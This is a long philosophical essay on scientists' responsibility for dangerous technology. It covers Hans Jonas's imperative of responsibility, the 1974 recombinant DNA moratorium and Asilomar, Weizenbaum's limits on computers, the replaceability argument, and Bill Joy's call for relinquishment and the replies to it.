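Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that a physicist should not have to answer for what people did with his discoveries, because he could not foresee it all. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas also held that nobody can tell where a powerful technology will lead, but he saw this as a reason to hold back.

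### Jonas on the reach of action

In Jonas's account, older moral codes assumed that the human condition would not change, that people could easily tell what was good for them, and that an act mattered only to those nearby and in the near future. "Love thy neighbour" concerns people who are alive at the same time and can meet. People could follow such a rule without a scientist's knowledge, and nobody blamed a well-meaning person for effects that appeared long afterwards. Nature fell outside ethics because people couldn't do it lasting damage. Jonas quotes a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* in which men plough the Earth year after year and it remains "unwearied".

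He argued that modern technology had overturned all this. It could damage the whole biosphere, and it was beginning to change human beings themselves through drugs, brain implants and genetics. Its effects spread around the world and far into the future. They also build on one another, so each generation faces circumstances that earlier experience doesn't cover. People therefore have a duty to find out what their inventions will do. But they know more about how to build things than about how to predict the effects, so "ignorance of the ultimate implications" becomes a reason for restraint.

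Under Immanuel Kant's best-known test, an action is permissible only if one could, without contradiction, will that everyone act on the same principle. Jonas pointed out that this test does not protect the future. One can imagine without contradiction that humanity comes to an end, or that one generation secures its happiness in a way that prevents later ones from existing. He proposed a new imperative, that the effects of our actions be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". The word "genuine" matters because he did not think survival was enough. He worried, for example, that rulers might keep a population docile with drugs or electrodes. Such a population might survive indefinitely and still have lost what he wanted to protect.

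He addressed the imperative to governments more than to individuals, because he thought one person's private acts were too small to affect humanity's future. But he saw that governments would find it hard to obey, because they answer to people now living and "the unborn are powerless". By the time later generations can complain, the culprits will be dead. It is less clear how the imperative applies to someone like a physicist at Los Alamos, whose work was neither private nor too small to matter.

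The essay ends with its author admitting that he is stuck. He thought science had given people enormous power while undermining the belief in objective norms that might have guided how they used it. He spent much of the 1970s trying to supply a foundation for such norms.

### Why bad forecasts should count for more

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, Jonas argued that when people don't know whether a technology will bring great benefits or ruin, they should give more weight to the forecast of ruin, even if it is no more likely to come true.

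He had three reasons. Evolution takes small steps and can survive many mistakes, whereas technology takes large steps and may not survive one bad one. Innovations also gather momentum, so people are freer to refuse the first step than the later ones. And humanity already has something precious to lose, which no improvement could replace. He allowed that a leader might take terrible risks to save a nation from destruction, but not to make a tolerable life better. Even to save a nation, he held, nobody may ever gamble with humanity's existence, according to the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*.

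This rule would stop the researcher with the cure, however many lives she expected to save. It would also have forbidden the Trinity test if the physicists had seen a real chance of igniting the air, so it is consistent with Compton's stated principle. Its great advantage is that nobody has to know whether the chance is three in a million or three in a billion, though treating those two risks alike is also a weakness.

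The rule works only if people take distant disasters seriously, and Jonas thought they usually don't. He therefore gave them two preliminary duties, first to picture the long-range effects of a technology and then to summon a feeling that fits them. He called this a "heuristics of fear". He thought we discover what we value in humanity by imagining its loss, just as a parent who fears for a child finds out how much the child matters to her.

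The fear Jonas meant was unselfish. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, notes that he once described it as an anticipatory pity for later generations "damned in advance". That is very close to compassion for people who do not yet exist. Jonas thought this fear could move people to act when a sound argument alone would not, and could show them what is at stake. But he did not base the duty on it. Someone who felt no pity for future people would owe them just as much, and would also have a duty to try to feel it.

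Ferguson answers the objection that nobody can feel an emotion on command by arguing that people have some control over what they imagine. A driver who narrowly avoided a crash at a junction can recall it whenever she returns there, and she will drive more carefully even if she doesn't feel afraid. On this reading, an engineer who imagines in detail how her work could go wrong, and who would suffer, has done what the duty requires.

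### The parent and the infant

Jonas modeled this responsibility on a parent's care for a newborn child, which he called the archetype of responsibility. He thought anyone who looks at a newborn can see at once that somebody must look after it, without a contract or any prospect of repayment. The duty falls on the parents because they brought the child into the world and its life is in their power. It covers everything the child needs and continues until the child can manage alone.

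Like the parent, builders may hold power over people who cannot bargain with them, and would have caused the danger those people face. But the comparison fits badly in other ways. A parent decides for a child because the child cannot decide for itself, whereas most people threatened by a dangerous technology are adults, who might reasonably want a say. The infant also already exists, so others can see that it needs help, which they cannot do for someone who will be born in 2300.

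Jonas's answer to this last difficulty was that the duty to keep humanity going is owed to the idea of humanity, not to particular future people, who have no right to be born. In the 1973 essay he had already written that the human series ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness. Here he differs from most further-loss theorists, who have good future lives in mind. His duty is also distinct from compassion, since a compassionate person who was sure that all later lives would be miserable might well hesitate to insist on them.

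### Objections to Jonas

If the forecast of ruin always takes priority, the rule may forbid almost everything, because someone with enough imagination can connect nearly any invention to a catastrophe. Jonas could reply that he meant it only for technologies with the power to destroy humanity or deform it. This helps, but people would still disagree about which technologies those are. The rule needs a further condition, such as requiring a mechanism that informed people can describe and have not ruled out. Teller's worry about burning nitrogen met that condition in 1942 but no longer did by 1975, after Batzel's colleagues had run their calculations.

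Inaction has risks too. A halt to virology might leave us helpless against the next natural pandemic, so both options have a gloomy forecast and the rule doesn't settle which to choose. Someone sympathetic to Jonas can reply that people can usually end a delay but can't undo an extinction. That is a good reason to prefer delay when both options carry some risk of the worst outcome. But it doesn't help the patients who die in the meantime, and there is some sign that Jonas gave their interests too little weight. In the 1973 essay he suggested that greatly extending human life, a "philanthropic gift" in its intention, might harm mankind by crowding out the young, though he admitted to a bias on the subject.

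Philosophers have worried more about where the duty comes from. Jonas's argument begins with biology, as Chernilo (2017) explains in *Responsibility*. Every living thing works to stay alive, so its own continuation has value for it. Jonas inferred that having purposes is good in itself, that existence is better than nothingness, and that beings with purposes therefore ought to exist. This appears to break the rule that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is, which philosophers trace to David Hume. Jonas knew that he was breaking it. Theis (2019) reports in *The Ethics of Responsibility* that Jonas thought one could get from "is" to "ought" only through metaphysics, meaning a theory of what it is to exist at all. Jonas added that anyone who denies the value of purposes has a purpose in denying it.

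That last reply is ingenious but doesn't prove much. Someone can have a purpose without thinking that purposes in general are good. The malaria parasite also strives to stay alive, and few people think they owe it anything. Jonas argued that humans matter more because they can take responsibility, and if they died out, nobody would be left to have duties. But then no duty would go unfulfilled either. Much of his practical advice doesn't depend on his metaphysics, because the danger to people now alive is already a strong reason for restraint.

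Jonas's politics are harder to defend. He said openly that survival might require limits on freedom, and that a well-informed and well-meaning tyranny might be better at imposing them than a liberal democracy. The philosopher Karl Popper publicly accused him of authoritarianism. Ferguson reports one defence, that Jonas described tyranny as a warning, to persuade people to act before it became the only practical choice. But Ferguson concludes that the burden of proof lies with anyone who proposes such measures. Ferguson also asks who should feel the fear and how much, since it can paralyse people as well as motivate them. One sensible answer is that people with more power to reduce a danger should feel more fear of it. There is little point in frightening a child about a dangerous laboratory, because she can do little about it, but the laboratory's director should feel some fear.

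### The recombinant DNA moratorium

While Jonas was looking for a theory, molecular biologists were deciding whether to stop an experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object that if the bacteria escaped, they might carry tumour-causing genes into people. Berg could not show that this was impossible, so he put the experiment off.

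Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a simple way to move genes into bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to do such experiments. Scientists at a conference that summer wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences about the danger, and the Academy asked Berg to form a committee. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science*. They called for a moratorium, an agreed and temporary halt, on two kinds of experiment: those that gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and those that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They acknowledged that the risk was only potential and that waiting would mean giving up some worthwhile science.

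About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the moratorium. They replaced it with containment rules that became stricter as an experiment's estimated risk increased, from ordinary good practice up to sealed laboratories. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, pressed for a second barrier, the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Only a handful of participants voted against the final statement. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made the rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed most of them over the following years as no evidence of special danger appeared.

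Asilomar therefore began with a pause in research and ended mostly with rules for doing it carefully. A permanent ban would have prevented scientists from using recombinant bacteria to make human insulin, as they did in 1978. Many people with diabetes now depend on this insulin.

As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the moratorium, whereas Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret had failed after one refusal. One difference was that Cohen and Boyer, who had invented the method, signed the request and so gave up some of their own lead. Berg's group also published its reasons, while Szilard had asked Joliot privately to keep silent. Few laboratories could yet do the work, and many of them relied on colleagues for enzymes and strains and on the same government agencies for money. The halt was also short, and scientists could argue for ending it at a meeting that was already planned.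 No enemy was racing them, and companies had hardly entered the field. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that a similar agreement would be much harder to reach once so many biologists had commercial interests. More laboratories would also mean more chances for one of them to go ahead in good faith, a problem now called the unilateralist's curse.

Some people may also have complied out of self-interest. Lawyers at Asilomar warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents, and several participants feared that Congress would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. These motives make Asilomar weak evidence that concern for others can restrain a whole profession, though they do not make the precautions less useful.

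The loudest complaint at the time was that scientists had made the decisions by themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy praised them for considering the consequences of their work but objected that they alone had imposed the moratorium and lifted it. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared them to arsonists setting up their own fire brigade. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of citizens to study them. After months of hearings, the panel let the work continue with some extra safeguards. Its members were not scientists in the field but coped with the technical evidence, which undermines the idea that only experts could have judged the research.

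Critics also object to the narrow agenda. The organisers set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings to concentrate on laboratory accidents. This made agreement much easier, but it meant that the Asilomar rules did nothing to prevent deliberate misuse. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to the meeting, was then starting a large secret programme to build biological weapons with the new genetics.

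In February 2025 about 300 people returned to Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting, *The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology*. The organisers invited ethicists, social scientists and security specialists as well as biologists, and this time they put biological weapons on the agenda, along with AI and the release of engineered organisms. Groups of participants drafted separate appeals instead of negotiating one set of rules. These changes addressed many of the old criticisms, but they made a single clear decision much less likely.

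A closer successor to Berg's letter had appeared two months earlier, in December 2024, when 38 scientists warned in *Science* about "mirror" bacteria. These would consist of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life and might therefore escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants. The scientists recommended that nobody make such bacteria unless strong evidence showed them to be safe. Some signatories had been working towards mirror life themselves, so, like Berg, they were asking for restraint in their own research.

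### Weizenbaum and the things computers ought not to do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that some refusals should be permanent. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning a user's statements back into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it, and that some psychiatrists took the idea of computer therapy seriously. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues proposed that a computer might one day treat several hundred patients an hour and so help hospitals that were short of therapists.

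In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that we should not give computers certain tasks, whether or not they could perform them. These included any role that depends on respect, understanding and love between people, such as therapist or judge. He also argued that we should not give computers work that demands wisdom, because nobody knew how to make them wise.

Weizenbaum also opposed projects with irreversible and partly unforeseeable side effects, unless they met a pressing human need that nothing else could meet. His example was automatic speech recognition, which he feared would make it cheap for governments to listen to everyone's telephone calls. His rule is similar to Jonas's but milder, and it resembles the test that Lipsitch and Galvani later applied to experiments on dangerous viruses.

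Colby had a compassionate reason to go ahead, and Weizenbaum's first argument does not really address it. A patient who has the choice may well be right to choose a human therapist over a program, but Colby was thinking of patients who had no such choice. Weizenbaum foresaw the danger of speech recognition well but undervalued its benefit, an error one would expect from someone who gives more weight to bad forecasts. Governments did gain the ability to search huge numbers of recorded calls, but the same technology lets people who cannot use a keyboard write letters.

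He also wrote that each person must act as if the future of humanity depended on him. Taken literally, this is almost always false, and most engineers know it. If one refuses to work on a project, her employer will usually hire another.

### The replaceability argument

According to the replaceability argument, refusing to do harmful work changes nothing because someone else will do it. AI researchers now give it as a reason for staying in their jobs, but it is much older than their field. Bethe used it to explain his work on the hydrogen bomb. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the British philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) observed that most people are reluctant to take the argument seriously but find it very hard to refute, especially if they judge acts mainly by their consequences.

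He separated it from a related excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. To test that excuse, he imagined a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each eats one villager's meal. Before they raid the village again a week later, the bandits begin to have moral doubts. Each plate holds 100 beans, so this time every bandit takes one bean from each plate, a loss too small for anyone to notice. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) reprints the passage, in which the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", although the villagers are as hungry as they were after the first raid.

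The bandits' reasoning is mistaken, and Glover thought the error was assuming that a harm too small to notice is no harm. He replaced that assumption with a principle of divisibility. If it takes 100 acts to do a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it. A bandit who takes a hundredth of a lunch from each of 100 people has taken one whole lunch, the same as in the first raid.

The principle works where harm builds up gradually, but other outcomes depend on a threshold. In an election, one more vote for the winner changes nothing unless the result is extremely close. Kagan (2011) argued that when many acts together do harm although no single act seems to make a difference, some act must tip the balance. Since nobody knows in advance which act it will be, each person should count her chance of tipping it. Dangerous research may well be like this. A thousand engineers might make no difference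 to whether a project succeeds until one of them has the idea that makes it work.

That chance may be tiny, and people tend to treat tiny chances as zero. Derek Parfit (1981), another British philosopher, thought this was a mistake whenever an act might affect very many people, because the large number roughly offsets the small chance. He argued that it is also a mistake to ignore tiny benefits spread over many people. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gave the example of engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If there are many nuclear reactors, each with a great many parts, and each part has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically, a disaster will happen fairly soon.

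The same book contains a crueller version of the bandits example. A thousand torturers each have a victim, and each turns a dial a thousand times until his victim is in agony. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns all thousand victims' dials once. No victim can feel the difference any one torturer makes, but they all end up in the same agony. Parfit thought the torturers were acting just as wrongly as before. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if by itself it harms no one.

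None of this fully answers the replaceability argument. The bandits and the torturers all take part, so we can blame them as a group, but the people who would have taken an engineer's job if she had refused it have done nothing. If a bandit stays at home and a stranger eats his share, the villagers still go hungry, and the principle of divisibility does not explain what good the first bandit did by staying away.

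### What one worker adds

Suppose a project has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, which is 80 million expected deaths. One worker adds a thousandth of that risk, or 80,000 expected deaths. If she refuses the job, the employer has a 90% chance of finding somebody who adds just as much. Her decision therefore makes a difference only one time in ten, so she is responsible for 8,000 expected deaths if she takes the job.

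Even if the replaceability argument is nine-tenths right, she still bears a lot of responsibility. Her share of the risk equals a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the same risk that Häggström considered for an AI product. She would have to be 99.99875% sure of being replaced to reduce her share to one expected death.

The calculation holds only if risk grows in proportion to the work and her replacement would be exactly as dangerous as she is. It leaves out what each of them would do otherwise. The replacement might leave a more harmful job to take this one, or might leave a job preventing accidents. It also leaves out any good the project might do, and counts only people now alive. Finally, it holds only if nobody learns of her refusal or copies it. Rotblat came close to meeting that condition when he left Los Alamos silently, but Wiener published his refusal.

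If each of 1,000 workers is responsible for 8,000 expected deaths, together they are responsible for 8 million. But the project's expected deaths total 80 million, so nobody is responsible for the other 72 million. The gap appears because the 90% chance of replacement holds only when one person refuses alone. If hundreds refused together, the employer would soon run out of qualified replacements. This is another reason the 1974 moratorium worked. Berg's group asked everyone who could do the experiments to stop at once, so hardly anyone was left to replace those who stopped.

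Some philosophers think the sum leaves out what matters most, which is what the worker herself does. A hired killer can't excuse himself by saying that his client would have found another. Glover discussed a principle of this kind and named it after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who had said that a brave person can at least make sure that lies do not enter the world through him. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) gives another objection, that it can be unfair not to do one's part even when doing it would change nothing. These replies explain why the hired killer is guilty, but they may not show how much the worker should give up for a refusal that probably won't save anybody.

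The argument's popularity is also a danger, because people who learn that they are replaceable can use the idea to excuse almost anything, and some will exaggerate how easily an employer could find somebody else. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) describes one proposed solution, keeping the argument secret from most people. That would be hard and a little insulting. A better precaution is to ask for evidence. An engineer who says she is easily replaced should be able to say who would replace her and how long her employer would take to find them.

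### Taking the job in order to do it carefully

The assumption that all workers are equally dangerous matters most, because dropping it can reverse the result. In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who has small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will pursue the research with more zeal.

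By the expected-deaths measure, George should accept, and so should some people in the worker's position. Suppose she is unusually careful and would add 60,000 expected deaths, 25% fewer than the typical recruit's 80,000. If she refuses, there is a 90% chance that someone replaces her, so the expected toll is 72,000. By taking the job she prevents 12,000 expected deaths. In general, she does good by accepting if the risk she would add is smaller than the typical recruit's risk multiplied by the chance that someone would replace her. She would need to add more than 10% less risk than the typical recruit if that chance is 90%, and more than 50% less if it is 50%.

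Williams objected that the calculation makes the answer look easy and treats George's deepest convictions as one more small item in the total. He did not claim that George would be wrong to accept. A person who must drop his principles whenever somebody worse is available has, in an important sense, no principles of his own. This seems right about George, but if he refuses, other people could die because the zealous man got the job. Somebody who cared mainly about those people, and not about his own moral purity, might accept the job with sorrow.

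The careful worker's case is open to more practical doubts. Most people believe they are more careful than average, so her estimate of 25% deserves some suspicion. Able people also tend to get more done. If she added 25% less risk for each piece of work but finished 25% more work than the typical recruit, she would add 75,000 expected deaths, 3,000 more than if she had stayed away. Her advantage also has to last. Snow described how scientists in government service gradually lost the power to say no. If, after ten years in the laboratory, she is only 5% safer than the person who would replace her, her staying increases the expected deaths, and by her own arithmetic she should leave.

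## Bill Joy's call to give up some research, and his appeal to compassion, 2000 to 2009

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in the magazine *Wired*, the computer scientist Bill Joy called on humanity to stop pursuing the most dangerous knowledge in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. He called this relinquishment. An employer can easily replace one worker who refuses a dangerous job, but Joy wanted everyone who could do the work to refuse. Readers could hardly dismiss him as an enemy of technology, because he was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company he had helped to found, and had written software that much of the early internet relied on.

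Joy dated his worry to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil expected people to merge with intelligent machines and become nearly immortal, and he gave Joy part of his forthcoming book. One passage described people drifting into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy found it persuasive, then learned that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought his actions murderous but felt he still had to answer the argument. Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, recalls that some critics tried to discredit Joy by linking him to Kaczynski, which was unfair, since a murderer can make a sound argument.

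### Why Joy thought the new technologies were worse than the bomb

Joy's first reason was self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ can copy itself, and he feared that robots and molecular machines would one day do the same. The worst accident he described was "gray goo", in which tiny replicating machines outcompete living things and destroy the biosphere.

His second reason was that far more people could cause a disaster. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials, secret information and large factories, so in practice only governments could do it. He wrote of the new technologies, "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He exaggerated, at least about biology, where practical skill matters a lot. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, nobody is known to have died.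 Still, techniques that only experts can manage today often become routine later, and Joy was writing about the decades ahead.

Joy also worried that companies were developing the new technologies for profit and under pressure from competitors, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. These companies could make money by spreading the technologies but not by publicising their dangers.

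He then considered two ways of escaping the danger without giving anything up, settling other planets and building defences. He asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind on Earth, and suspected that the settlers would take their problems with them. As a defence, Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that the shield might attack the biosphere itself. He thought that shields against engineered germs and robots would be at least as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop, and concluded: "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment".

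This is the weakest step in his argument. A shield that copies itself may well be as dangerous as gray goo, but a vaccine or an air filter isn't. Joy dismissed defences against genetic engineering in a couple of sentences, although these were the most familiar defences, against the nearest threat.

### What relinquishment would require

Joy wanted limits only on technologies that were "too dangerous" and on "certain kinds of knowledge", but he never said how to identify them. He did not propose to end all three fields, and he thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably good, if its makers took proper care.

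Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The United States had realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to invent, but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy called this a "shining example", but the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme. He also said that relinquishment would need a verification system like the one for biological weapons, on a far larger scale, but the 1972 treaty has never had inspectors. The chemical weapons treaty does have them and would have been a better model.

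Joy admitted that inspection would be harder for commercial technologies than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors would have to monitor computer networks as well as laboratories, and companies would need new ways to protect their trade secrets. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations, "even at high personal cost". This duty would fall on them more than on others because outsiders might be unable to tell forbidden work from legitimate work.

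Joy's reasons for fearing the new technologies are also reasons to doubt that relinquishment could succeed. If one person with the right knowledge could cause a catastrophe, an agreement would have to bind everyone, indefinitely. He knew that people can copy ideas freely and that no one can take an idea back once it has spread. Relinquishment therefore has its best chance before anyone makes the discovery, which is when its supporters have the least evidence of danger.

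Joy worked on making software more reliable and believed that this made the world safer and better. He wrote that he would be "morally obligated to stop this work" if he came to believe the opposite, and that he could now imagine that day coming.

This test is more permissive than his public proposal, because he would stop only if he came to think his work did more harm than good. The researcher with the cure, who expects to save 90 million lives against 8 million expected deaths, could pass it, although Joy might well have wanted her project relinquished. The test also relies on a builder's own opinion of her work, and people tend to think well of what they have spent years doing. To make it stricter, a builder could decide in advance what evidence would change her mind and ask somebody else to judge whether it had appeared.

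### Joy's turn to fraternity and compassion

Near the end of the essay, Joy asks what people should want instead of unlimited technical progress. He takes an answer from *Fraternités*, in which the French writer Jacques Attali describes four visions of an ideal world. People first hoped for Eternity in the company of the gods, then for Liberty. When they saw that some people's liberty in a market society limited other people's, they sought Equality. The fourth ideal, Fraternity, rests on altruism and is the only one in which each person's happiness depends on the happiness of others.

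Attali's scheme helped Joy see what troubled him about Kurzweil. Joy saw near immortality through robotics as a new attempt at Eternity, and he doubted that it was the best ideal to pursue, given the risk of extinction. He looked for a new ethical basis in *Ethics for the New Millennium*, a 1999 book by the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan Buddhist leader. He took from it the ideas that the most important thing is to live with love and compassion for others, and that societies need a stronger sense of universal responsibility and of their interdependence.

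He also took from it the claim that neither material progress nor the power of knowledge is the key to happiness. This supports his argument, because if more knowledge and goods would not make people much happier, they lose less by giving some up. The claim is doubtful as a general rule, since international surveys usually find that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, although the link with day-to-day moods is weaker. The claim is most plausible for people like Joy and his readers, who already had plenty. A patient with an untreatable disease would lose much more from relinquishment.

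Joy's case for giving up some research does not strictly need compassion, because he appeals mainly to the common-sense wish to survive. But that wish, like the self-interest Russell appealed to, is unlikely to restrain an individual builder, whereas compassion might.

At the end of the essay, Joy recalls a scene in the film *Manhattan* in which Woody Allen's character lists the things that make life worth living and finishes with the face of the woman he loves. Joy writes that he remains optimistic because of "our great capacity for caring". He offers little evidence for this, and his own account of the arms race suggests that people can care deeply about their own families while their governments prepare to destroy everyone's families. Psychologists have since studied whether people can extend their concern to billions of strangers.

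### The reasoning in *Ethics for the New Millennium*

The Dalai Lama wrote for readers of any religion or none. He thought an ethics based on religion would persuade too few people, and that religions disagree about what is permissible. He therefore started from a wish he believed everyone shares, to be happy and avoid suffering. According to the Los Altos Study Group's *Study Guide for Ethics for the New Millennium* (2004), he judges an act by its effect on other people's happiness, the person's intent, the nature of the act and, above all, the person's motivation, which includes the deeper dispositions behind a conscious intention. He also distinguishes suffering with natural causes, such as old age, from suffering that people cause, and holds us responsible for the latter.

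An atheist can accept all of this, but the argument has a gap like the one in Jonas's. Even if everyone wants to avoid suffering, it doesn't follow that I should care about yours. The usual way to close the gap is to ask what makes my own suffering bad. If it is bad because of how it feels, and not because it happens to me, then yours is bad for the same reason.

The Dalai Lama next appeals to interdependence, using the Buddhist idea of dependent origination, which Publishers Weekly's review of *Ethics for the New Millennium* explains as the principle that nothing arises or exists of itself. In its strong form, this means that the boundary between oneself and others is less real than it seems, so a person's interests are never wholly separate from other people's. Few people would accept that without some Buddhist philosophy. A duty on technologists needs only the weaker claim that our actions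 affect people far away. An engineered germ that spreads around the world is a clear example.

His ethic of restraint asks people to control anger, greed and other destructive emotions so that they do not harm anyone. It does not ask them to give up research, but emotions can affect research too. Joy quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had felt the "glitter" of nuclear weapons and thought that their illusion of unlimited power was partly responsible for the arms race. A designer who had learned to distrust that excitement would be more likely to stop in time.

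Under the ethic of compassion, people should relieve suffering as well as avoid causing it, for strangers and enemies as well as friends. This does not require religion, though it is hard. But compassion is not always a reason for relinquishment. A compassionate geneticist would think about the people a disease is killing now as well as those an engineered plague might kill later.

Finally, universal responsibility is everyone's duty to consider how their actions affect all other people. Because everyone has this duty, it does not by itself give technologists a special responsibility. That follows only if we add facts like those Joy supplies about what technologists know and can prevent.

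The emphasis on motivation suits dangerous technology less well, because good intentions don't make a laboratory accident less deadly. The Dalai Lama partly addresses this with a chapter on discernment, which means carefully weighing what an action will do.

The Dalai Lama later addressed scientists directly. In a passage from *The Universe in a Single Atom* (2005) that ValoreBooks reprints, he says that ethics applies to the pursuit of science, not only to its uses. The Society for Neuroscience's *Dalai Lama Urges that Ethics Be a Guide* (2005) reports that, at a conference that November, he asked neuroscientists to let compassion and other shared principles influence the direction of research. These statements are closer to Joy's position than anything in the earlier book's argument, though the Dalai Lama did not propose a list of forbidden knowledge.

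### Max More on the people who need the technology

The philosopher Max More answered Joy within weeks in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He belonged to the transhumanist movement, which wants to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. He objected that relinquishment was both unworkable and "ethically appalling".

On the first, he pointed out that the world's six billion people did not agree on such matters and would not all read the Dalai Lama and accept Joy's plan. Many of them badly needed the technologies' medical and material benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which were easier to detect than these technologies. He argued that if only responsible people gave up the research, the knowledge would belong to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition", so he wanted open societies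 to develop the technologies faster and concentrate on defences.

More is right that agreement would be very hard to reach, but Joy did not expect a book to produce it. He asked for treaties and inspectors, and admitted that people would resist them. More also never answers Joy's worry that the defences might be as dangerous as the weapons. More's point about partial relinquishment is stronger, because a country that stops studying dangerous viruses may be less able to make vaccines against them. But the point applies less well to a project that nobody else has started, since a country that rushes into it may give its rivals a reason to follow.

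His second objection was based on compassion. Billions of people were suffering from diseases that genetics and nanotechnology might cure, and implants were already restoring some people's hearing. He could not reconcile the "deliberate indulgence of continued suffering" with any plausible ethics. He compared ageing and death to a "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time. Others have since argued more fully that delay leads to deaths.

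Joy had acknowledged the promise of cures and longer lives but said little about what the sick would lose by waiting, so this criticism is serious. But "serial extinction" is misleading, because when people die one at a time, others are born and humanity survives. More's objection also applies only to a ban that covers the useful research, and it is unclear how much of that research Joy meant to stop.

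More admitted that he and Joy also differed in their values. He thought survival alone was not enough, and that even if relinquishment made survival more likely, it might not be the most ethical choice for people who valued knowledge and progress. Jonas had agreed that survival was not enough, but he concluded that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence. A person may reasonably risk his own life to transcend his limits, but More needed a further argument to show that he may risk the lives of people who don't want to take that risk.

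Toth-Fejel (2000), in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, made a different moral objection. In Kaczynski's scenario, machines do all the work and the masses become a useless burden on whoever controls the machines. Toth-Fejel, an engineer who had written a thesis on self-replicating machines, replied that people have worth because they exist, not because of what they produce. If he is right, nobody should call the masses superfluous. But a ruthless elite might disagree, so the danger would remain.

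### Kurzweil's selective limits

Kurzweil thought the dangers were serious, although Joy's critics often cast him as the optimist in the debate. In Partisan Review (2002), Kurzweil recalled a Nobel Prize-winning biologist saying that nobody would see runaway nanotechnology for a hundred years. Kurzweil thought this was a good estimate at the current rate of progress, but he believed the rate doubled every decade, so a hundred years' worth of progress would take about thirty years.

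According to the Extropy Institute, Kurzweil favoured a "fine-grained" relinquishment that would forbid particular dangerous designs and leave the rest of a field open. Drexler had already suggested one such rule, that molecular machines should need an ingredient that is rare in nature to keep working, so that any that escaped could not spread far. Kurzweil combined these limits with heavy investment in defences.

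This proposal is better than a broad ban because it gives up fewer benefits and tells engineers what to do. It deals well with accidents but poorly with malice, since someone who wants to cause a plague will ignore the design rules. It is also closer to Joy's position than the labels of optimist and pessimist suggest. Joy had never asked to end whole fields, and in October 2005 he and Kurzweil wrote an article in *The New York Times* calling the American government extremely foolish for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed around 50 million people. They wanted limits on publishing such information and a large programme to develop defences against new viruses. By his later TED talk, Danaylov notes, Joy was advising people to proceed with caution and saying that we can steer the future even if we can't choose it.

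### Brown and Duguid on the brakes Joy missed

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher, thought Joy had overlooked society's influence on technology. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they argued that forecasters look at a technology in isolation and count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if the first step made all the later ones trivial. In the 1970s, experts predicted that the United States would have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Protesters, regulators, accidents and costs had limited construction. Genetically modified crops had seemed equally unstoppable until consumers boycotted them and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

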